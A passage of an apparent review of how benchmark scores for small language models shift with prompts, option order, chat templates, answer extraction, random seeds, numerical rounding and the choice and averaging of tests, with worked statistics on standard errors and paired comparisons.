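Phi-4-mini's accuracy on SST-2 varies by 8.4 points depending on the prompt, and Mistral-7B's varies by 50, although Mistral-7B has nearly twice as many parameters. A published SST-2 score for Mistral-7B therefore means very little without the prompt, and the same is true of AG News scores for every model in the table.

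A model's scores may vary little across prompts on one benchmark and a lot on another. For example, Qwen-2.5-3B has the smallest spread on SST-2 and the second largest on AG News. A small spread isn't necessarily a good sign, since a model that gives the same wrong label under every prompt has a spread of zero.

The DeepSeek spread probably comes from replies that ended before the answer, rather than from prompt wording. A spread of 91.6 points means that the model's worst accuracy on SST-2 was at most 8.4%, while random guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. The model learned from DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length before answering, and 32 tokens leave little room for that. If many replies did end before the answer, the spread mostly measures extraction failure, which leaving out the reasoning prompt was supposed to prevent.

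Karmakar and Chatterjee found that larger models were not consistently less sensitive to prompt wording. They compared models' rankings by size and by spread using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). The correlation would be clearly negative if larger models were less sensitive. It was +0.26 on SST-2, +0.47 on MNLI, −0.24 on AG News, +0.02 on ARC-Challenge and +0.30 on MMLU-Pro.

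None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the sample could easily miss a moderate link in either direction. The sample also has only one or two models per family, and removing just the DeepSeek model lowers the SST-2 correlation from 0.26 to about 0.12. The tests were all in English, and none involved code or long written answers. The data do support Karmakar and Chatterjee's narrow conclusion that nobody should use size as a stand-in for robustness to prompts among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

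Spreads from different papers are hard to compare too. Adding a prompt can raise the difference between the best and worst scores but never lower it, so a spread measured over twenty prompts will tend to be larger than one measured over four.

### The order of the options

The order of the answer options is also part of the prompt, and small models are surprisingly sensitive to it. Bsharat, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) tested this with *Mobile-MMLU*, their benchmark of 16,186 questions that people might ask on a phone, on topics such as first aid, cooking and travel. They compared models' scores when the right answer was always in the same position with their scores when the options were shuffled.

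| Model | Right answer always A | Right answer always D | Shuffled (four runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.8% | 87.7% | 65.1–65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.7% | 83.3% | 69.9–70.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.2% | 56.5% | 54.6–55.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7% | 37.4% | 40.9–42.1% |

Gemma-2-2B beats Phi-3.5-mini by 22 points when the correct answer is always A and loses by 50 when it is always D. No real benchmark is that lopsided, but one with somewhat too many As would favour Gemma without anyone noticing. Shuffling the options is an easy remedy. When Bsharat and colleagues shuffled all of them, the four runs in the table stayed within about a point of one another.

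They also noticed that small models tend to choose the longest option. In their benchmark they made the wrong options at least as long as the right one.

### With and without the chat template

Chen and colleagues found that testing chat-tuned models with their chat template often lowered the score, even though these models are normally used with it. In an appendix to the MobileMoE paper, they compare three ways of running MMLU-Pro on 13 chat-tuned models, always with five solved examples. The benchmark's official program has the model write out its reasoning without the chat template. The LM Evaluation Harness can either do likelihood scoring or have the model write out its reasoning with the template. For GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, they used only the two Harness methods, with no solved examples.

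| Model | MMLU-Pro, official program | MMLU-Pro, likelihood | MMLU-Pro, chat template | GPQA, likelihood | GPQA, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.1% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8% | 19.1% | 13.0% | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| MobileLLM-Pro | 10.9% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 38.8% | 31.5% | 48.9% | 34.3% | 43.9% |
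| MobileMoE-L | 34.0% | 29.3% | 33.9% | 33.8% | 26.8% |

On MMLU-Pro, nine of the 13 models score lower with the chat template than under the official program, three of them by one percentage point or less. Gemma 3 1B falls from 16.1% to 0.0%, and Gemma 3 270M falls from 11.3% to 0.0%.

Lack of knowledge can't explain a score of exactly zero, because random guessing among ten options gets about 10%. The extractor must have found almost no usable answers. The chat template can't fully explain this, since Gemma 3 1B gets 25.3% on GPQA with a chat template. That is only chance level, but it shows that the model produced answers the Harness could extract. The fault probably lies in how the template, the five examples and the extraction rule worked together on MMLU-Pro. The comparison can't confirm this, because the chat run and the official program differ in their prompts and extraction rules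 as well as in the template.

For their main results, Chen and colleagues used the official program for MMLU-Pro and likelihood scoring for GPQA. They explain that the templates introduced bias and collapse, that most models score higher with the methods that don't use a template, and that every model is then treated the same way. This is a sensible reason not to use the chat run as it stood, since readers would learn nothing from a score of zero for Gemma 3 1B.

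But the choice lowers Qwen3.5 2B's scores by ten points on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and Qwen3.5 2B is one of the strongest rivals to Chen and colleagues' own MobileMoE-L. Their table gives MobileMoE-L an average of 44.4 over eight advanced benchmarks and Qwen3.5 2B 42.7. To their credit, they also publish the scores from the chat runs. Using those for MMLU-Pro and GPQA changes the averages to 43.5 for MobileMoE-L and 45.1 for Qwen3.5 2B, which puts Qwen3.5 2B ahead. The chat scores are more relevant to someone who plans to use Qwen3.5 2B in a chat app.

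The template may also explain an odd result for MobileLLM-Pro, an earlier phone model from Meta. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version beats Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on 11 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also found the base version ahead, with an average of 47.0 on 14 benchmarks, against 41.6 for Gemma and 42.5 for Llama. For the chat-tuned versions, however, they report 40.0 for MobileLLM-Pro, 44.0 for Gemma and 46.9 for Llama. Their description of these 14 tests mentions no chat template, and MobileLLM-Pro is one of the four models that scored higher with one on MMLU-Pro. Chat tuning may have made the model worse, or the model may depend on its template more than the others do.

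### The same two models in four papers

A model's published MMLU score reflects all of these choices. Four papers report scores for Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B or a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Chen and colleagues used the Harness, as did Bsharat and colleagues. *MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues, 2026) presented every task as a conversation and scored the final response. *MobiBench* (Hariharan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) ran models on a gaming laptop with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on consumer hardware.

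| Model | MMLU | Source | Stated settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 26.2% | Chen and colleagues | Harness, five examples |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat-tuned | 40.0% | Chen and colleagues | Harness, five examples |
| "Gemma3-1B" | 29.9% | Huang and colleagues | Conversation, final response |
| "Gemma 1B" | 22.9% | Hariharan and colleagues | llama.cpp on a GPU, 1,000 questions |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 31.4% | Chen and colleagues | Harness, five examples |
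| Llama 3.2 1B, chat-tuned | 46.1% | Chen and colleagues | Harness, five examples |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat-tuned | 45.9% | Bsharat and colleagues | Harness, no examples |
| "Llama3.2-1B" | 49.3% | Huang and colleagues | Conversation, final response |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat-tuned | 60.3% | Bsharat and colleagues | Harness, no examples |
| "Llama 3B" | 21.6% | Hariharan and colleagues | llama.cpp on a GPU, 1,000 questions |

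The three scores for the chat-tuned Llama 3.2 1B range only from 45.9% to 49.3%, but Gemma's vary more. Gemma trails Llama by 6 points in Chen and colleagues' tests and by 19 in Huang and colleagues' table. Someone choosing between the two for a phone might accept the first gap in exchange for something Gemma does better, but probably not the second. Mixing up the versions can even reverse the ranking, since the chat-tuned Gemma beats the base Llama by 8.6 points. A table that lists only "Gemma 3 1B" and "Llama 3.2 1B" wouldn't reveal the mistake.

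It is unclear why Huang and colleagues report 29.9% for Gemma. The conversation format may have suited the model badly. They also don't state whether they ran the two rival models themselves or took the numbers from elsewhere. If they took them from elsewhere, the settings in the table may not apply.

The 21.6% for "Llama 3B" is the strangest figure, since it is below the 25% expected from guessing and less than half the score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama in Bsharat and colleagues' tests. It is very unlikely to reflect the model's actual ability. Phi-2 got 58.4% under HELM but 24.3% in MobiBench, where every model scores between 19% and 27% on MMLU, roughly what guessing would get.

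The models' abilities are even less likely to explain the results on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options. "Llama 3B" answers 5.5% of them correctly, or 55 of the 1,000 questions, while random guessing would get about 250 right. For a score to be that far below chance, something must be systematically pushing the recorded answers away from the right ones. Phi-2 gets 8.2% on SciQ, yet a version compressed to about 3 bits per weight gets 25.5%, even though compression doesn't add scientific knowledge.

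Missing answers don't explain the low MMLU score for "Llama 3B", since Hariharan and colleagues count only one unreadable reply. The extractor may have picked the wrong letter from the other 999 replies. Or the right answer may have been in the same position every time, which can greatly lower the score of a model that tends to choose another position. On a laptop processor, Gemma 1B and TinyLlama both got exactly 233 of 996 MMLU questions right. This would happen if both runs recorded the same letter for every question, or if somebody copied a row of the table by mistake.

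Hariharan and colleagues don't give the prompt, the extraction rule or the exact version of "Llama 3B", which may not have had 3 billion parameters. On MMLU it generated 238 tokens per second, compared with 167 for Gemma 1B on the same graphics card. It used about as much memory as Gemma 1B and far less than Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

So we can safely infer that 21.6% doesn't measure what the model knows. We can't attribute the gap between 21.6% and 45.9% to any one cause, because the two tests differ in the questions they sampled, the software, probably the numerical precision, and apparently the method of getting an answer. Reading the saved replies would probably explain the gap in an afternoon, since twenty are usually enough to show whether the model answered "B" and the program recorded something else.

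### Is an unreadable answer a wrong answer?

There is a decent argument for counting extraction failures against the model instead of repairing them all as measurement errors. A model on a phone often passes its output to another program, such as a calendar or a home-automation app, and a correct answer is useless if that program can't read it. A developer would want to know if a model can't put one letter where the prompt asks for it. On this view, the low score is fair, and constrained decoding hides a real weakness.

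The argument for penalizing format errors applies only when the model disobeyed the prompt. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's main experiment, the prompt asked for reasoning first, and the scoring rule penalized the models for doing so. That is purely a measurement error. Mistral-7B's missing confidence numbers are different, because the prompt asked only for a number and an app that relied on it would break.

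Even then, failing to follow a benchmark's format is a poor guide to how a model will behave in an app that uses a different format. The best example is Gemma 3 1B, which scored 0.0% on MMLU-Pro. Chen and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, and used the chat template. Gemma followed instructions better than Llama 3.2 1B on that test, scoring 63.7% to Llama's 58.7%.

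The same goes for some coding scores. SmolLM2 360M gets 0.0% on HumanEval and 22.8% on MBPP, although both ask for short Python programs. Chen and colleagues cite the zero as an example of small models collapsing on advanced tasks, but it may well come from a formatting problem, since the model solves more than a fifth of MBPP.

Cut-off replies need a separate judgement, because the token limit may reflect a real constraint. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning is one model that has lost marks through missing answers. At the 61 tokens per second that Chen and colleagues measured for MobileLLM-Pro on a Galaxy S25, 256 tokens take about four seconds. If users won't wait longer than that, a model that hasn't answered by then has failed. But if the limit is just a default that nobody thought about, the marks lost to it don't show how well the model would work in use.

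A single accuracy can't serve both purposes, because it mixes two quantities. If the harness counts unreadable replies as wrong, then:

accuracy = share of readable replies × accuracy among readable replies

A model that gives readable replies to 60% of the questions and gets 90% of those right scores 54%, the same as a model that gives readable replies to 90% and gets 60% of those right. A developer who can use constrained decoding should try the first model, which may improve a lot when forced to answer in the right format. It may not reach 90%, because the questions it answered readably could have been the easier ones. Without constrained decoding, the second model is the better choice if an unreadable reply crashes the app, and the first is better if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

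## How much scores vary by chance

Two evaluators can use the same prompt, template, scoring program and extraction rule and still report different scores. They may have drawn different questions. If the model samples its words at random, it may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Small rounding differences between machines can also change a reply, even when the decoding settings don't use random sampling. On a 30-question test, each of these can change a score by more than the gap between the two models being compared.

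### The standard error of an accuracy

The questions in a benchmark matter mainly as a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from that larger set. A model that would get 60% of the larger set right might get 57% or 63% on one draw. The standard error gives the typical size of this miss:

- SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

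Here p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way contain the model's accuracy on the larger set about 95 times in 100.

For a model that scores 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 4.3 points either way. The interval is much wider on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition that researchers often use to test reasoning models, because one year of AIME has only 30 problems. For a model that scores 50% on 30 problems, the interval is about 18 points either way, so the model's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

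| Test | Questions | 95% interval at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | ±17.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±7.0 points |
| Manik and Wang's smaller samples | 238 | ±6.4 points |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee's samples | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| OLMES samples | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| Mobile-MMLU | 16,186 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many questions. Gemma 4 E2B leads Gemma 3 27B by one point on GPQA Diamond, which is two questions out of 198. That gap would be too small to distinguish from chance even if both models had reasoned in writing.

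The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, but often they aren't. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it tripled. Such corrections are apparently rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation programs report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

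### Is a three-point lead real?

Suppose one paper reports 60% for model A and another reports 63% for model B, each on 500 questions. The errors in the two scores combine:

- SE of the difference = √(SE of A² + SE of B²) = √(2.19² + 2.16²) = 3.1 points

The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −3.0 to +9.0 points, so A could easily be the better model. Distinguishing a three-point lead from chance would have taken about 2,000 questions in each paper.

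If both models answer the same questions, a better test is available. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. The questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. What matters is the share d of questions that exactly one model gets right. With g for the gap in accuracy:

- SE of the paired difference = √((d − g²) ÷ n)

In each row of this invented example, A gets 300 of the 500 questions right and B gets 315.

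| Only B right | Only A right | Standard error | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20 | 1.5 points | +0.1 to +5.9 |
| 85 | 70 | 2.5 points | −1.9 to +7.9 |
| 126 | 111 | 3.1 points | −3.0 to +9.0 |

The lead narrowly passes the test in the first row and fails it in the other two. The last row assumes that the two models' successes are unrelated, and it gives the same interval as the comparison between papers. Readers can't tell which row applies from the published averages, 60% and 63%. They would need the paper to report each model's result on each question, or at least the standard error of the paired difference, as Miller recommends.

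*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In this example that is 2.2 points, which is what we would get if exactly one of the two models answered correctly on about 120 questions. B would then need a lead of 4.3 points instead of 6.0, so a three-point lead would still be too small even with pairing. Pairing helps most when the models are very similar, such as a model before and after some extra training.

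Readers can also use Wang's rule for a rough check when a paper gives only averages. The rule works only if both models answered the same questions in the same setup, which is rarely true of scores from different papers.

### The same questions, run again

A program samples a model's words using a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, so a different seed gives different replies. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran two small reasoning models on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each, using three seeds and eight attempts at each problem per seed.

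| Model and test | Seed 42 | Seed 1024 | Seed 65536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 43.8% | 47.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, average of four competitions | 34.0% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, average of four competitions | 63.5% | 62.2% | 63.1% |

Each AIME score for Qwen3-1.7B averages 240 answers, yet the three scores differ by up to 4.6 points. The averages over four competitions vary less, but changing the seed can still affect them as much as the method being tested. Li and colleagues tested a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. With seed 42, one version of the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 33.96% to 35.31%. Without this training, the model also averaged 35.31% with seed 65536.

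Someone comparing only those two runs would have concluded that the training did nothing. Li and colleagues compared the models under each of the three seeds, and the trained one led every time, by 1.3 to 1.7 points. The training may therefore produce a small gain, although a single run could not have shown it.

Scores also vary by chance in larger models. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, on a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) warn that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME. They observed this in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models as well as their own.

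How much do repeated runs help? That depends on how much of the noise comes from the answers and how much from the choice of questions:

- total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's changing answers

Averaging K attempts per question divides the second part by K and leaves the first part unchanged. Miller works through a case in which the model almost never answers some questions correctly, almost always answers others correctly, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The changing answers then account for two-thirds of the variance. Four attempts per question halve the total variance, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The 240 AIME answers still cover only 30 problems, so putting n = 240 into the formula would give an interval that is much too narrow.

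Repetition is more powerful in combination with pairing, which reduces the noise from the questions. Wang estimates the smallest difference that an evaluator can reliably detect on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, between two typical models with about 50% accuracy:

| Method | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many attempts | 8 points |
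| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts | 2–4 points |

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to stop answers from changing, unless people will actually use the model that way. Under greedy decoding, a model with a 60% chance of producing the right one-word answer always produces it, and one with a 40% chance never does. The score stops changing between runs, but it depends more on which questions happen to be in the test, and more attempts can't reduce that noise.

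### Which reasoning gains survived

In early 2025, many groups trained small models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, and often reported large gains on AIME. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked how many of these gains were not due to chance.

They first measured how much scores vary by chance by running nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 problems) and MATH500, which has 500 problems. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The paper describes these as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 can hardly be a standard deviation. If a model's answers to AIME's 30 problems vary independently, the standard deviation between runs can't be much above 9 points for any model.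 The 15 points are more likely the difference between the best and worst of the 20 runs. Either way, a paper that reports one run, or the best of several, could show a sizable gain even if its method improved nothing.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested the published models on one type of rented machine with one harness, tuning the decoding settings for each model. They used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for MATH500. These are the results for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B and seven models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning. In the AIME columns, the figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds. The standard deviation was 3.3 to 5.7 points on AMC and at most 1.9 on MATH500.

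| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
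| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found almost none of the 10 to 15% gains reported for the Open-RS models, and no significant improvement in STILL-3. They judged the gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL to be modest and mostly confined to AIME 2024, and accepted only DeepScaleR as clearly better across the benchmarks.

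The verdict on Open-RS is convincing, but the distinction between FastCuRL and DeepScaleR is less so. FastCuRL scores slightly higher on AMC and MATH500, and DeepScaleR's advantage comes mainly from AIME 2025, where it leads by 3.3 points. Averaging ten seeds divides the standard deviation across seeds by √10, so seed noise alone gives that lead a standard error of about 1.8 points. The lead would have to be about 3.5 points or more to be significant at the usual 5% level.

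Averaging over ten seeds doesn't remove the noise from the choice of problems. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. Removing the 4.8 points due to seeds leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or nearly 7 points. The different set of 30 problems could therefore explain the model's drop from 28.7% on AIME 2024 to 22.3% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on the 2025 exam as overfitting to the 2024 one. They may be right, but 30 problems a year is weak evidence for it.

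Other kinds of training did better. When developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning written by larger models, the gains were larger than the variation expected from chance. One of the resulting models, OpenThinker, improved on the original from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024, from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025, and from 77.1% to 88.3% on MATH500. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved base models, although often by less than ordinary chat tuning did. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math went from 64.3% to 79.4% with a method called Oat-Zero, while Alibaba's chat-tuned version scored 82.9%.

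Scores also depended on the machine. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same tests on five computing clusters with different graphics processors, averaging over several seeds. The average AIME 2024 scores still differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for R1-Distill-7B. Some of this is probably seed noise, which alone would typically produce a gap of 3 to 6 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages.

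### Rounding that changes the answer

A graphics processor rounds numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each addition rounds back down to 1.

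The order of additions depends on the type of processor, how many processors share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests they handle at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. A server's reply to one person can therefore depend on how many others are using it.

The effect is usually too small to matter, but sometimes two tokens are almost equally probable and rounding determines which one the model picks. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one system. On another system, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. A single different word can change the rest of the reasoning and lead to a different answer.

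Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with greedy decoding, which people often assume gives the same reply every time. They ran four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. FP16 is a more precise 16-bit format, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
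|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The two R1-Distill models vary most on AIME. They write long chains of reasoning, so rounding has more chances to change a word, and their two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging replies to over 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its AIME scores were no steadier with greedy decoding in BF16 than with random sampling. The standard deviation with greedy decoding was 9.15 points, higher than the 6.3 that Hochlehnert and colleagues found between seeds.

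When models sample their output, rounding seems to affect scores much as a change of seed does. With 16 sampled attempts per problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average AIME score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between systems, close to the roughly 1.6 points that seed noise of 6.3 points would produce when averaged over 16 attempts. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation between systems fell to 0.4 points.

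Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their own method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 bits, which takes a third less memory than full FP32. Several sampled runs are better for comparing models where resources allow. FP32 makes a greedy run repeatable, but its score on 30 problems still has an interval of up to 18 points either way.

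### What more runs cannot repair

Confidence intervals cover only random variation. If two papers measure different things, more questions and seeds will narrow each paper's interval, but they won't make the two scores comparable.

Llama3-8B scores 60.2% on ARC-Challenge when it is scored on the text of the options and 78.6% when it is scored on their letters. The benchmark has 1,172 questions, so each score has an interval of less than 3 points either way. The difference between the two scores would therefore be statistically significant, even though both come from the same model.

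Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, found a similar problem when they tested whether models can write commands for particle-physics software. Their scoring program rejected any command wrapped in formatting marks. On the five requests they examined, 17 locally run models passed 2 times out of 85. When they stripped the marks and any visible reasoning from the same saved replies, the passes rose to 11. Running the models a hundred more times under the first rule would have made the estimated pass rate more precise, but it would have stayed near 2%.

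Decoding settings can also change scores. Even after averaging over seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy change by up to 15 points as they raised the temperature from 0 to 1. If one paper samples at a temperature of 0.6 and another uses greedy decoding, neither paper's error bars include the effect of that difference.

A narrow interval can even result from a fault in the evaluation. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.0% on MMLU-Pro, apparently because the harness couldn't parse the model's answers, and the formula gives that score a standard error of zero.

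## How task choice, averaging and training on test material affect rankings

Even when confidence intervals are narrow, a paper's choice of benchmarks and its method of averaging their scores can each decide which model ranks first. Models also differ in how thoroughly their developers have prepared them for the tests.

### Four papers with no benchmark in common

The benchmark lists in four papers from 2026 overlap little. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 300 million parameters from Alibaba's MNN Team, and *Ministral 3* (2026) covers models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. The other two are *IronLLM* (2026) and the paper by Huang and colleagues on Meta's MobileLLM-Flash. The table lists the text benchmarks that appear in at least two of the four papers, with the number of solved examples in the prompt. The first three columns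 are for base models.

| Benchmark | MNN-Pocket | Ministral 3 | MobileLLM-Flash | IronLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | – | not given | 25 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| PIQA | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU | – | 5 | – | 5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 5 | 5 | – | 5 |
| TriviaQA | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Natural Questions | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 0 | – | – |
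| GSM8K | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| MATH | 4 (500 problems) | 2 | – | 4 |
| HumanEval | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| MBPP | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| C-Eval | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| CMMLU | 5 | – | – | 5 |

Another 12 benchmarks appear in only one paper each, and none of the 28 appears in all four papers. IronLLM has by far the longest list, and the other three papers have almost no results that can be compared with each other. Counting only benchmarks run with the same number of examples, MNN-Pocket and Ministral 3 share one (MMLU-Redux), MNN-Pocket and MobileLLM-Flash share one (ARC-Easy), and Ministral 3 and MobileLLM-Flash share two (TriviaQA and Natural Questions).

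Benchmarks overlap much more between papers from the same company. The MobileMoE paper by Chen and colleagues, also from Meta, uses all nine of MobileLLM-Flash's benchmarks with the same numbers of examples.

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Qwen3-0.6B gets 56.9% on IFEval in Alibaba's report and 64.2% in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). Liquid AI averages four versions of the IFEval score, two strict and two lenient, which may explain some of the gap. Mistral avoided this problem by rerunning rival models in its own evaluation program, but that only helps readers if all the models they're comparing are in Mistral's table.

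### Scores near chance

According to *IronLLM*, most existing benchmarks are too hard for models with around 0.6 billion parameters.

On GPQA Diamond, for example, random guessing gets about 50 of the 198 questions right. Alibaba's team tested seven base models with 0.27 to 0.6 billion parameters, which got between 43 and 60 right. All seven scores fall within the range of 38 to 61 that random guessing would produce about 95% of the time. The best and worst models were 17 questions apart, and the best and worst of seven random guessers would typically be about 16 apart. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* nevertheless describes its model as leading its size group on this test, with 54 right answers to Gemma 3 270M's 51.

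In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the base version of Gemma 3 4B scores 15.0% on GPQA Diamond, more than three standard errors below chance. The scoring program probably failed to extract some of the answers, as with Gemma 3 1B's 0.0% on MMLU-Pro.

A common way to make such scores easier to interpret is to rescale them so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 100%:

- rescaled score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

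A score of 28% on a four-option test is rescaled to (0.28 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.04, or 4%. The formula assumes that a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the rescaled score. Real models can often rule out an option or two on the questions they can't answer outright, so the 4% is a rough estimate of k.

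Rescaling doesn't remove noise. On a four-option test, it divides the standard error by 0.75, so an error of 3 points becomes 4.

The *Compact Language Model Index*, a ranking of 18 very small models, rescales every score and keeps the negative ones. On ARC-Challenge, 12 of the 18 models score below zero. The test includes only questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong, so its wrong options may well mislead a weak model. Keeping the negative scores is sensible, because raising them to zero would remove the losses from unlucky guesses but keep the gains from lucky ones.

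### How averaging picks the winner

Raw averages give less influence to tests with few options. Going from guessing to a perfect score adds 50 points on BoolQ, which has two options, 75 on ARC-Easy, which usually has four, and 100 on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. Rescaling removes this difference, and it can reverse a close result. In Huang and colleagues' table, MobileLLM-Flash 650M leads LFM2 700M by 48.57 to 48.52 on the raw average of nine tests. With all nine scores rescaled, LFM2 leads by 29.2 to 28.9. Neither lead means much, but Huang and colleagues' claim to the highest average in every size class depends on the raw-average lead.

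Mixing raw and rescaled scores is worse than using either kind alone. Suppose model A scores 70% and 40% on two four-option tests, and model B scores 60% and 49%. A has the higher average on raw scores, 55.0 to 54.5, and also when both tests are rescaled, 40.0 to 39.3. But if only the second test is rescaled, B leads by 46 to 45, because each raw point on that test counts a third more than a point on the first.

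The weights matter even when all the scores are on the same scale. This invented example has three knowledge tests, one arithmetic test and one coding test:

| Model | Science | History | Law | Arithmetic | Code | Average of five tests | Average of three abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 62 | 30 | 30 | **48.0** | 40.0 |
| B | 52 | 50 | 54 | 40 | 38 | 46.8 | **43.3** |

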